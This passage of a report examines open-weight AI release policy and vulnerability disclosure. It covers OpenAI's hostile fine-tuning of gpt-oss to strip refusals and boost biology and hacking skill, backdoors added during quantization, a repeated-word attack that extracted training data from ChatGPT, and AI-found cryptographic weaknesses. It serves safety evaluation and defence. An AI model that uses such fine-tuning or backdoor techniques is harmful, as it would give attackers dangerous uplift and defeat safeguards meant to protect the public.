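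Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by training the larger of its two models further. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had skilled staff and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

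They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", meaning it significantly helps beginners create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 below that level.

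In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Neither the model nor o3 ever got through a simulated network without hints.

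OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

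Other choices may have made the model look safer than it is. The hostile training used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and the team did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Such a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, while attackers have as long as they like and can use methods invented after the weights came out.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had one reference to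 a confidential draft removed. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This matters because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, was close to High. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the assessment depended heavily on the fourth.

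In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the decision relied on an internal framework without outside oversight, and on a comparison with other models, which shifts as those models improve. The complaint about oversight is more justified for the threshold than for the tests, which outsiders did examine. Wallace and colleagues partly concede the point about comparisons, warning that open models could reach a dangerous level through a series of small steps.

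OpenAI still did far more than its competitors. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, argues that evaluation methods designed for closed models overlook risks specific to open ones. It proposes "proportional evaluation" instead, which has four elements. Of 37 open-weight model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, the review found that only one fulfilled all four elements and most fulfilled none.

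This review and the survey of ten families agree closely, though they are not fully independent because Casper helped write both. Casper and colleagues say developers do so little partly because no standard procedure exists, hostile fine-tuning takes time and computing power, and companies have limited incentives to pay for it. A developer that tests thoroughly may also find a reason to delay a product that its rivals will release anyway.

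Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after the period RAND covered, and the British and US governments' assessment of K3 covers only cyber capabilities. In the US, government review may not provide the missing assessments. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models.

### Releasing in stages

Tests cannot reveal everything people will do with a model, which is one reason to release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Today a developer would usually offer the model as a hosted service first and watch how people use it. It could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues suggest not blocking harmful training data at this stage, so that the developer can see what people would do with the weights. It can then add safeguards or decide not to release the weights.

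A developer can give users some of a model's benefits without handing over the whole model. It can keep a few layers of the network on its own server and let the rest run on the user's machine, but the server and the machine must communicate for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion. It can tie the model to particular secure chips, but few people own them. It can also distribute the model in encrypted form, but current methods only work for models with tens of millions of parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than K3.

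Staging protects the public only if the developer waits long enough to learn something and is willing to stop the release. The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied open-weight models, quotes an estimate that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Developers under commercial pressure can seldom wait that long. A criminal who knows the weights are coming can also behave well until they are released. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for a more modest reason, to give its security partners time with the model before attackers had it, and even a few weeks are useful for that.

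### Documentation, companion tools and watermarks

Most people who download a model mean no harm, but they can still cause it by using the model for something it does badly. A good model card can prevent some of this harm. Developers can also publish screening programs alongside the weights, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done. Anyone can switch these programs off, but an honest company building a chatbot for schools has good reason to leave them on.

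Good documentation would also let outsiders judge the other measures, but developers document them poorly. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had said they filtered harmful content from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they knew the filtering had worked. The UK AI Security Institute has written an example checklist of questions for developers to answer about each release.

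Complete openness about safeguards helps attackers, because an exact list of what a developer removed shows them what to put back. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but not the documents they had filtered out. OpenAI described its hostile training only in outline. In both cases, other researchers still had enough information to criticise the method.

A developer can also put a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies the model later. A watermark can help investigators work out which model somebody used or altered, but it doesn't prevent misuse. Fine-tuning, merging two models or compressing the weights can erase current watermarks. The UK AI Security Institute compares them to fingerprints, which are useful to the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

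### Deciding not to release

If the other measures are not enough, the developer can withhold the weights. This prevents most of the harm that depends on having a copy, as long as nobody steals or leaks them. But researchers and small businesses lose the benefits of a release, and a competitor can still publish a similar model.

A developer can usually choose something between full release and none. Meta kept Muse Spark closed but still offers a small open model, and a developer could publish a filtered version of a model while hosting the full one. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and some weights shared only with verified users for approved purposes. For developers who regret a release, the UK AI Security Institute suggests stopping downloads to slow the spread and offering a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner.

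A developer that sets its thresholds for what counts as too dangerous after seeing the test results will be tempted to choose ones that its model passes. METR would prefer companies to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. But because new tests keep appearing, it accepts regular updates, as long as the company shows the thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

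## Which practices of open-source software work for AI models?

Open-source software, like published model weights, can't be recalled, and attackers can read every line of it. Banks, hospitals and governments still rely on it, partly because programmers have spent decades developing ways to find flaws, repair them and check that a download is genuine. Many of these methods also work for the code around an AI model, but several fail for the weights because they depend on features of source code that weights don't have.

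### Public review

Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, so a stranger may notice a mistake that its author missed. This works only if the code is readable and somebody competent reads it, and often nobody does. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. A missing check let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The faulty lines had been public for more than two years, but the project had about one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations.

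Someone using the name Jia Tan helped maintain xz, a compression tool found on most Linux computers, for about two years, then in 2024 hid a backdoor in it that could give an attacker control of a machine. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins took half a second longer than usual. Reviewers had missed it, but because the source was public, Freund could trace the delay to its cause before most Linux users received the new version.

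Public code makes review possible, but usually somebody has to pay for it. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, had two critical flaws for more than a decade. A developer saw the first signs of one in 2024, while fixing a problem that paid auditors had reported. AI is making review cheaper. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find out how attackers could exploit the same flaw. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

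Weights don't meet the first condition. A reviewer who opens a weights file sees billions of numbers and no explanation of what the model will do. Researchers can locate some behaviours, such as refusal, but they can't list a model's abilities by reading its weights. They have to test for them, and they will miss any they don't think to test for. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in files of test data, which reviewers rarely inspect, and a weights file likewise consists entirely of data rather than readable code.

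Public review works for the software used to test and load models. In 2023 people noticed that Meta's largest LLaMA model scored about 49% on a popular exam with one testing program and 64% with two others. Because all three programs were public, people could trace the gap to differences in how they posed the questions and scored the answers. Public review has also improved file formats. Developers used to share weights in a format called pickle, whose files can run hidden commands when opened. Hugging Face created a replacement, safetensors, that stores only the numbers and their labels. Hugging Face and two partners then commissioned an outside security audit of it.

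### Reproducible builds

Most people run programs that someone else has compiled, or translated from source code into instructions for a computer. They can't easily tell whether that person added anything. With reproducible builds, compiling the same source code gives exactly the same file every time, so anyone can check a program by compiling it again and comparing the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites continuous tests in which over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, could be rebuilt exactly.

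Training a model is the equivalent of compiling software. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run, even with all the data and code. Those who could would probably get slightly different weights, because processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences grow during training.

Liu and Tsai studied quantization, which takes much less computation than training. People who run a model at home usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. The person who makes this copy is usually not the model's developer and could alter the weights in other ways. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat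 the conversion. All lacked a description of the software environment, for which the file format has no field.

This result measures record-keeping, not whether the copies can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they matched none of the main four-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. One compiler setting made the results agree across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Publishers of quantized copies could therefore adopt reproducible builds with fairly little effort.

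Only an exact match is good enough. Liu and Tsai tried to detect tampering statistically, without an exact rebuild, but their test missed a small, carefully targeted change. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful copy will contain it too.

### Fixes, versions and issue trackers

A programmer can often repair a flaw by changing a few lines, then run the program's tests to see whether anything else broke. Some flaws are harder to repair. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first of the two PHP flaws was in memory management, which nearly every request uses, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted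 for months. But the team knew where the problem was, and once Calif had shown how serious it was, they fixed it in about ten weeks.

A model's bad behaviour may have no such location. Fine-tuning often only hides the behaviour, and reliably removing the knowledge behind it may require repeating pre-training, which only a few organisations can afford.

Fixes also spread less easily among AI models than in open-source software. When a software library is fixed, Linux distributors can pass the new version to every program that uses it. A model's descendants contain their own altered copies of its weights, so correcting the original does not fix them. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face in which some had tens of thousands of descendants. Each descendant would need its own repair and tests.

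Issue trackers, the public lists where users report problems, work better for AI models. They are useful when a maintainer can reproduce what the user saw. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that nobody at PHP rules on a security report until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce it. These checks take time. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 numbered flaws and also handled over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described something the team couldn't reproduce.

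A model may give a harmful answer only once in fifty attempts, so a useful report has to include the exact version, the settings, the prompt and how often the problem occurred. These details are easier to provide for downloaded weights than for a hosted model that the developer may change overnight. It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw in a model than in conventional software. Everyone agrees that something is wrong if strangers can run their own code on a web server, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should explain how a poison works.

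### The PHP flaws and a dangerous model

Some flaws are too dangerous to post on a public tracker before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, and everyone keeps it secret until an agreed date. On 11 August 2026, Calif told PHP's developers that an attacker could run code on many PHP servers without a password. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found the same underlying problem. The two flaws received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for software flaws, and each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. PHP's developers gave the fixes to some large web hosts and distributors in advance.

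The day before the release, PHP announced when it would come, without describing the flaws. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes PHP's warning that it might release earlier if details leaked. By then secrecy was already failing. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the CVE numbers began circulating on forums on 20 October, and people everywhere then started looking for the flaws. PHP moved the release from 22 to 21 October. Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack and deleted it, but copies spread. Then the distributor Chainguard published its corrected version more than six hours early, so attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

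Governments took websites offline as a precaution, including more than 30 British services. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Even so, Whittaker judges that the secrecy largely held, because the mass break-ins that many expected did not follow. Luck may also have helped, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December the debate had turned to whether the industry had overreacted, the question in the headline of *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

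Now suppose that a month after a developer publishes a model's weights, a researcher discovers that the model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The same steps would go as follows:

| Step | PHP flaws | Dangerous ability in released weights | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the problem | Calif ran a working attack | Experts judge the model's answers, since nobody can safely test the weapon | Partly |
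| Privately tell someone who can fix it | PHP's security team | The developer, who no longer controls the copies | Partly |
| Find the cause | PHP reused half-prepared data after running out of memory | Nobody can point to a faulty line | **No** |
| Number it and list affected versions | Two CVE numbers | CVE numbers identify software flaws, and thousands of descendants need testing | **No** |
| Write a fix | New releases for four versions of PHP | The developer can train a safer model, but the old one stays as it was | **No** |
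| Help trusted parties early | Some hosts and distributors got the fix | Hosts can withdraw the model and health agencies can prepare, but they have nothing to install | Partly |
| Publish the details | Website owners learn that they must update | Attackers learn which model to download | **No** |
| Install the fix | Website owners, who want to be safe | Attackers, who want the ability | **No** |
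| Find out who is still exposed | Researchers can scan the internet for old versions | Nobody can count private copies | **No** |

The most important difference between open-source software and AI models is who installs the fix. Old copies of PHP keep working, as old copies of models do, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. But the owners of those servers have a reason to update, because they are the ones in danger. Somebody who wants to misuse a model has every reason to keep the old copy, so even a perfect fix from the developer wouldn't protect anyone from them.

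Many flaws in models are more like the PHP flaws. If a shop's chatbot reveals customers' addresses when someone phrases a request in a certain way, the shop will gladly install a corrected model or a filter. Coordinated disclosure suits such cases. It can also help when the dangerous ability is hacking, because defenders can repair the software that the model would attack. For a danger like the biological one, the private warning has to come before the developer publishes the weights, which is a good reason to let outsiders test a model during a staged release.

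### Reporting flaws in models

In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever sometimes made it output text memorised from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, following a custom from software security because AI had no settled procedure for this.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, a group that included specialists in security, machine learning and law, proposed three changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported. Researchers should use a standard form to record which system they tested, what happened and how to reproduce it. Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security flaws, and should promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Someone should also coordinate reports that concern several companies, because a trick that defeats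 one model's safeguards often works on others.

The second proposal matters most for closed models, where a developer can cut off a researcher's account. People who study downloaded weights don't face that threat, but they may not know whom to tell about a flaw. They may need to reach the original developer, fine-tuners, hosts and businesses that use a derived model under another name. A shared catalogue of flaws would help these businesses even when no fix exists, because they could switch to another model or add a filter. An entry for a dangerous ability would have to leave out the details, and even then it might alert people who want to misuse the model.

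### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets people check that a file comes from whoever claims to have published it. This works for any file, including model weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signing program computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It lists all the files in the release and their hashes, including the weights, settings and any datasets, and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then recompute the hashes and check the signature. Since the signature is a separate file, the developer doesn't need to repackage the model.

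Secret keys can be stolen, so the open-source project Sigstore lets developers sign without keeping one for long. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a method in which the developer's training system proves its identity to a certificate authority, much as a person logs in to a website. The authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system then records the signature and certificate in a public log. If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can see the entry. Users can check the signature even after the certificate expires, or let a site such as Hugging Face check it for them.

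A signature protects only people who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but that people who deploy them must set up the check at download themselves.

People can also read too much into a valid signature:

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered these files since the signing? | Yes |
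| Which identity signed them? | Yes, unless somebody has stolen the key or account |
| Is the signer honest? | No |
| Did the developer train the model on the data it describes? | No |
| Is the model safe, or free of hidden behaviour? | No |
| Is a quantized copy faithful to the signed original? | No |

The xz backdoor shows why the signer's honesty matters. Jia Tan, by then an official maintainer, signed the malicious releases with valid signatures. Liu and Tsai point out that someone dishonest who quantizes a model can likewise add a backdoor and validly sign the result. They recommend that whoever converts a model also sign a record of the original weights, the settings and the software environment, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

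### Lists of components

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that when PHP released its fixes, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it. With a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of everything a product contains, they would have found out in minutes whether they ran PHP.

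An AI bill of materials extends the list to the training datasets, the model that the developer started from and the software needed to run the result. In a GitHub discussion about model signing, a user called ralphbean writes that the signature shows that the files are authentic, a provenance record describes how the developer built the model, and the bill of materials lists what went into it. A government trying to avoid Chinese technology could have learned from a good bill of materials that Thinking Machines Lab had used Kimi K2.5 in training Inkling.

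Software tools can produce much of an ordinary list of a program's components automatically by scanning its files. A scan of a model can find the code libraries but not the training data, because the weights contain no record of which documents were used, so the buyer has to trust the developer's account. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that there is no efficient cryptographic way to tie a statement about training data to the finished model. Maruseac and colleagues plan to include such statements in the signed file. A signature wouldn't show that a statement is true, but it would make it harder for the developer to deny having made it, which could matter in court.

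### Licences

Open-source licences rely on copyright. Because others need the author's permission to copy a program, the author can attach conditions. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 requires little more than keeping the copyright notices. A reciprocal (copyleft) licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Courts enforce these conditions. In 2008 a US appeals court held, in a case about model-railway software, that someone who breaks them can be liable for copyright infringement.

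Copyright normally protects works by human authors, but a machine computes a model's weights. If weights have no copyright, a licence may bind only people who agreed to it as a contract, and not someone who gets a copy from a friend. Reciprocal terms would probably require the maker of a fine-tuned model to share it, because it contains an altered copy of the original weights, but they might not cover a new model trained on the original's answers, which copies no weights.

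Some developers write their own licences to prevent misuse. BLOOM's licence, for instance, prohibits using the model to give medical advice and requires people who share modified versions to pass on the restrictions. Traditional open-source licences allow any use, partly because programmers doubted they could enforce limits on use. To enforce a limit, a developer has to learn what somebody is doing on a private computer, identify that person and sue, perhaps in another country. Meta called the reported Chinese military use of Llama unauthorised but could do little else about it.

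These licences influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, and a hosting site can remove a model that breaks its terms. But they do little to stop criminals, and they make it harder for honest users to work out what they are allowed to do. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, lists restricted licences, software licences applied to things that aren't software and unlawful changes of licence among the obstacles to open AI. He recommends a suitable open licence for each part of a release, such as Apache 2.0 for code, the Community Data License Agreement for data and Creative Commons Attribution for documents. This would remove some confusion, though it wouldn't settle whether copyright covers weights.

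### Documentation on open platforms

Users can't read a model's weights, so they depend on documentation more than software users do. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, a site for sharing code. They recruited them through personal contacts, social media and direct messages, and accepted only adults in the US or EU. Fourteen had fine-tuned other people's models, and two had built foundation models. Each interview lasted 30 to 65 minutes. Nine developers also let the researchers analyse their published documents. One researcher coded all the transcripts for recurring themes, and the group discussed and revised the codes.

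These developers were often unsure what to write in their documentation, whereas earlier research on company teams had found that people mostly knew what to write but lacked time or support. Several doubted that anyone wanted more than a short description and instructions. One had carefully documented his model's ethical risks but never received a comment on that section. Another said users "don't find it necessary". Many users skipped the documentation and asked the developer questions on the chat service Discord.

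The developers also tended to report whatever was easy to measure. One tested his model for bias with a well-known set of face photographs because the test was simple to run and other people used it. He didn't report how often the model made things up, because he rarely saw companies use tests for that. Another said he would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". Some withheld details of their training data because it contained copyrighted material or might help a competitor.

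It was also unclear who should document what. Fine-tuners expected the original developer to cover risks such as bias, while others left them to whoever put the model into a product. But fine-tuning can change those risks a great deal. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned versions were 21 times as likely as the original to produce toxic text, so the original developer's test results may be of little use in judging a fine-tuned version.

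With 17 volunteers, the study can't show how common these attitudes are, but it suggests that a platform would gain little by simply making every section of a model card compulsory. Developers who don't know how to measure bias would probably write, as in the study's example card, that the model may be biased, like all large language models.

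## When should research findings be published, delayed or withheld?

Developers also decide whether to share what they have learned, such as a training technique, a way round a safeguard or a weakness in widely used software. Findings are harder to control than models. A company that hosts a model can cut off a user who abuses it, but it can't take back a finding once someone has read it. The idea behind an attack may also fit in a paragraph, so it spreads more easily than a large file of model weights.

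Keeping a finding secret gives uncertain protection, because other people may discover it too. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept the details of its training secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published an account of how it had trained the model. OpenAI's announcement had already shown competitors that this kind of training worked. (OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent.)

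Many findings help both attackers and defenders, like Arditi and colleagues' discovery of the internal pattern behind refusals.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers openness about several things, including a developer's science, source code, safety techniques and goals. He expects most openness to do good in the short term, because more people can use the knowledge. He is more worried about openness when someone is close to building very advanced AI.

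Suppose the leading developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to make its system safe. It can take the six months and still be first. But if it has published its methods all along and the rival is only three months behind, it will lose the lead by taking the same precautions. Open science can therefore make developers less willing to take any precaution that slows them down. Sharing safety techniques has the opposite effect, because it makes precautions easier for everyone to take.

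This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to improve safety, though it might just as well use it to sell more. Bostrom also acknowledges that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. His assessment depends partly on whose interests count most. People alive today may gain from getting advanced AI sooner, while future generations have more to lose if developers rush.

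### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Many computer security specialists believe that disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't simply adopt this belief when deciding what to publish, because it depends on how easily software makers can distribute fixes. If a paper explains how to imitate someone's voice from a short recording, fraudsters can use the method immediately, but the defence may require millions of people to stop trusting voices on the telephone.

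Researchers deciding whether to publish can ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether those attackers have the skill to use it. They can also ask how many people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and what it would cost to put in place.

How much a publication adds to the risk of misuse depends on its form as well as its subject. A proof that an attack is possible in principle gives a criminal much less than a working program. The added risk also depends on what others can already do, as the students' copy of GPT-2 showed.

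Researchers have to consider together how fast defenders can respond and how likely others are to rediscover the attack. Suppose a researcher finds an attack on an encryption method that defenders need two years to replace, and a hostile state will discover the same attack independently in one year. If the researcher publishes everything today, users are exposed for two years. If the researcher says nothing, defenders don't start replacing the method until somebody notices the attacks, so users are exposed for at least two years. If the researcher warns everyone but withholds the details of the attack, defenders start today and users are exposed for only one year.

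Attackers also learn from a warning that there is something to find. If it halves the time they need, users are exposed for eighteen months, which is still better than two years. But this advantage shrinks as a warning reveals more.

### Options between silence and full publication

| Option | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay publication | Defenders get time to prepare, if they know about the problem | Someone else may find or leak the result |
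| Notify affected parties | People who can fix the problem start early | The finder chooses who hears, and everyone else stays exposed |
| Publish the result without the method | Everyone learns that they need to act | Outsiders must trust the claim, and attackers learn where to look |
| Prove that the result exists | Outsiders can check the claim without learning the method | This is possible only for some claims, and it usually reveals the target |
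| Have experts review it before release | Specialists can catch mistakes and exaggeration | The finder may choose the reviewers, and rumours can spread |

Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, offers unusually good ways to prove that a secret result exists. Someone who can break a code can prove it by solving a public puzzle that nobody else can solve. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing researchers used one to show that they had designed a more efficient quantum attack on a common type of encryption, without publishing the design. A researcher can also publish a hash of an unpublished paper, which later proves that the paper existed on that date, though not that it is correct.

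Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a smaller advance against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to the newsletter of the company Qtonic Quantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and coordinated the July publication with them. The designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. Publishing the attack put no users at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK.

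The HAWK attack was also easier for outsiders to check than the AES attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but a human expert often still has to check that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

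### The lattice results of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in regular grids of points in very many dimensions. Two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. They are designed to withstand the quantum computers expected to break much of today's encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that an internal version of Claude found the results. One paper describes an attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

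Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The group published its own assessment on the same day as the papers.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack matters in theory but threatens nobody today. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which for the simplest lattices of this kind means that the number of steps grows roughly like

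n^(c log n)

where n measures the size of each component of the lattice and c is a constant. With c equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. The new attack therefore gains an enormous advantage once n is large enough.

The real standards never reach that point. They keep n at 256 and become more secure by using more components, which makes the new attack much slower. The panel estimated that even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer to break this way. Previously known attacks need much less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform. The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but it expected others to improve the attack.

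Outsiders could check this for themselves. A day later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own analysis, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which also concluded that the results did not break lattice cryptography. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

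Anthropic said it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. This important claim was harder to check, because no proof can show how hard the company looked. CIRG therefore urged AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

The review period also allowed rumours to spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the main methods protecting today's internet. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, complained that security staff had wasted time answering questions about a theoretical result. The complaint about wasted time is fair, but it supports a shorter review or a brief early statement of the subject, not publishing such a result without review.

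### The undisclosed weaknesses of 5 December

Two days after the lattice papers came out, US agencies disclosed a separate problem. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

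On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

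Nobody could verify the discovery from this statement. The best outside evidence came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain had learned of it from the US through classified channels. Whitehouse's confirmation makes it unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood the result, but it gives other cryptographers nothing to check. NIST's statement doesn't help much either, because the agency's confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

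Specialists quickly began guessing which algorithms were affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might still be acceptable for a time. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, advised people to assume both were affected. In *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, Shostack (2026) writes that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

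These guesses show how hard it is to warn people about a weakness without revealing where it is, because operators need to know what to replace and attackers can read the same advice.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Systems affected | Future standards, in theory | Some cryptography now in use |
| Who heard first | Several members of an expert panel | The US government |
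| What outsiders could verify | The theorems, their proofs and the estimated cost of the attack | Nothing directly |
| What outsiders had to take on trust | How thoroughly Anthropic had looked for other attacks | The weaknesses, their severity and the discovery dates |
| Official response | NIST stayed confident in its standards | The NSA urged an immediate speed-up |
| Other effects | Two weeks of rumours, then public analysis within a day | Bitcoin fell sharply, and companies brought forward their upgrades |

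The market effects are hard to separate because the announcements came so close together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply as bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply. The practical effects are clearer. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for upgrading their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030.

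The case for withholding the method is strong. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a working attack could expose many people in the meantime. Others will probably find the weaknesses too, since two companies found them separately, but even a year's delay would be valuable. The delay would also help protect messages that spies have already recorded and hope to decrypt later, because many secrets matter less as they age.

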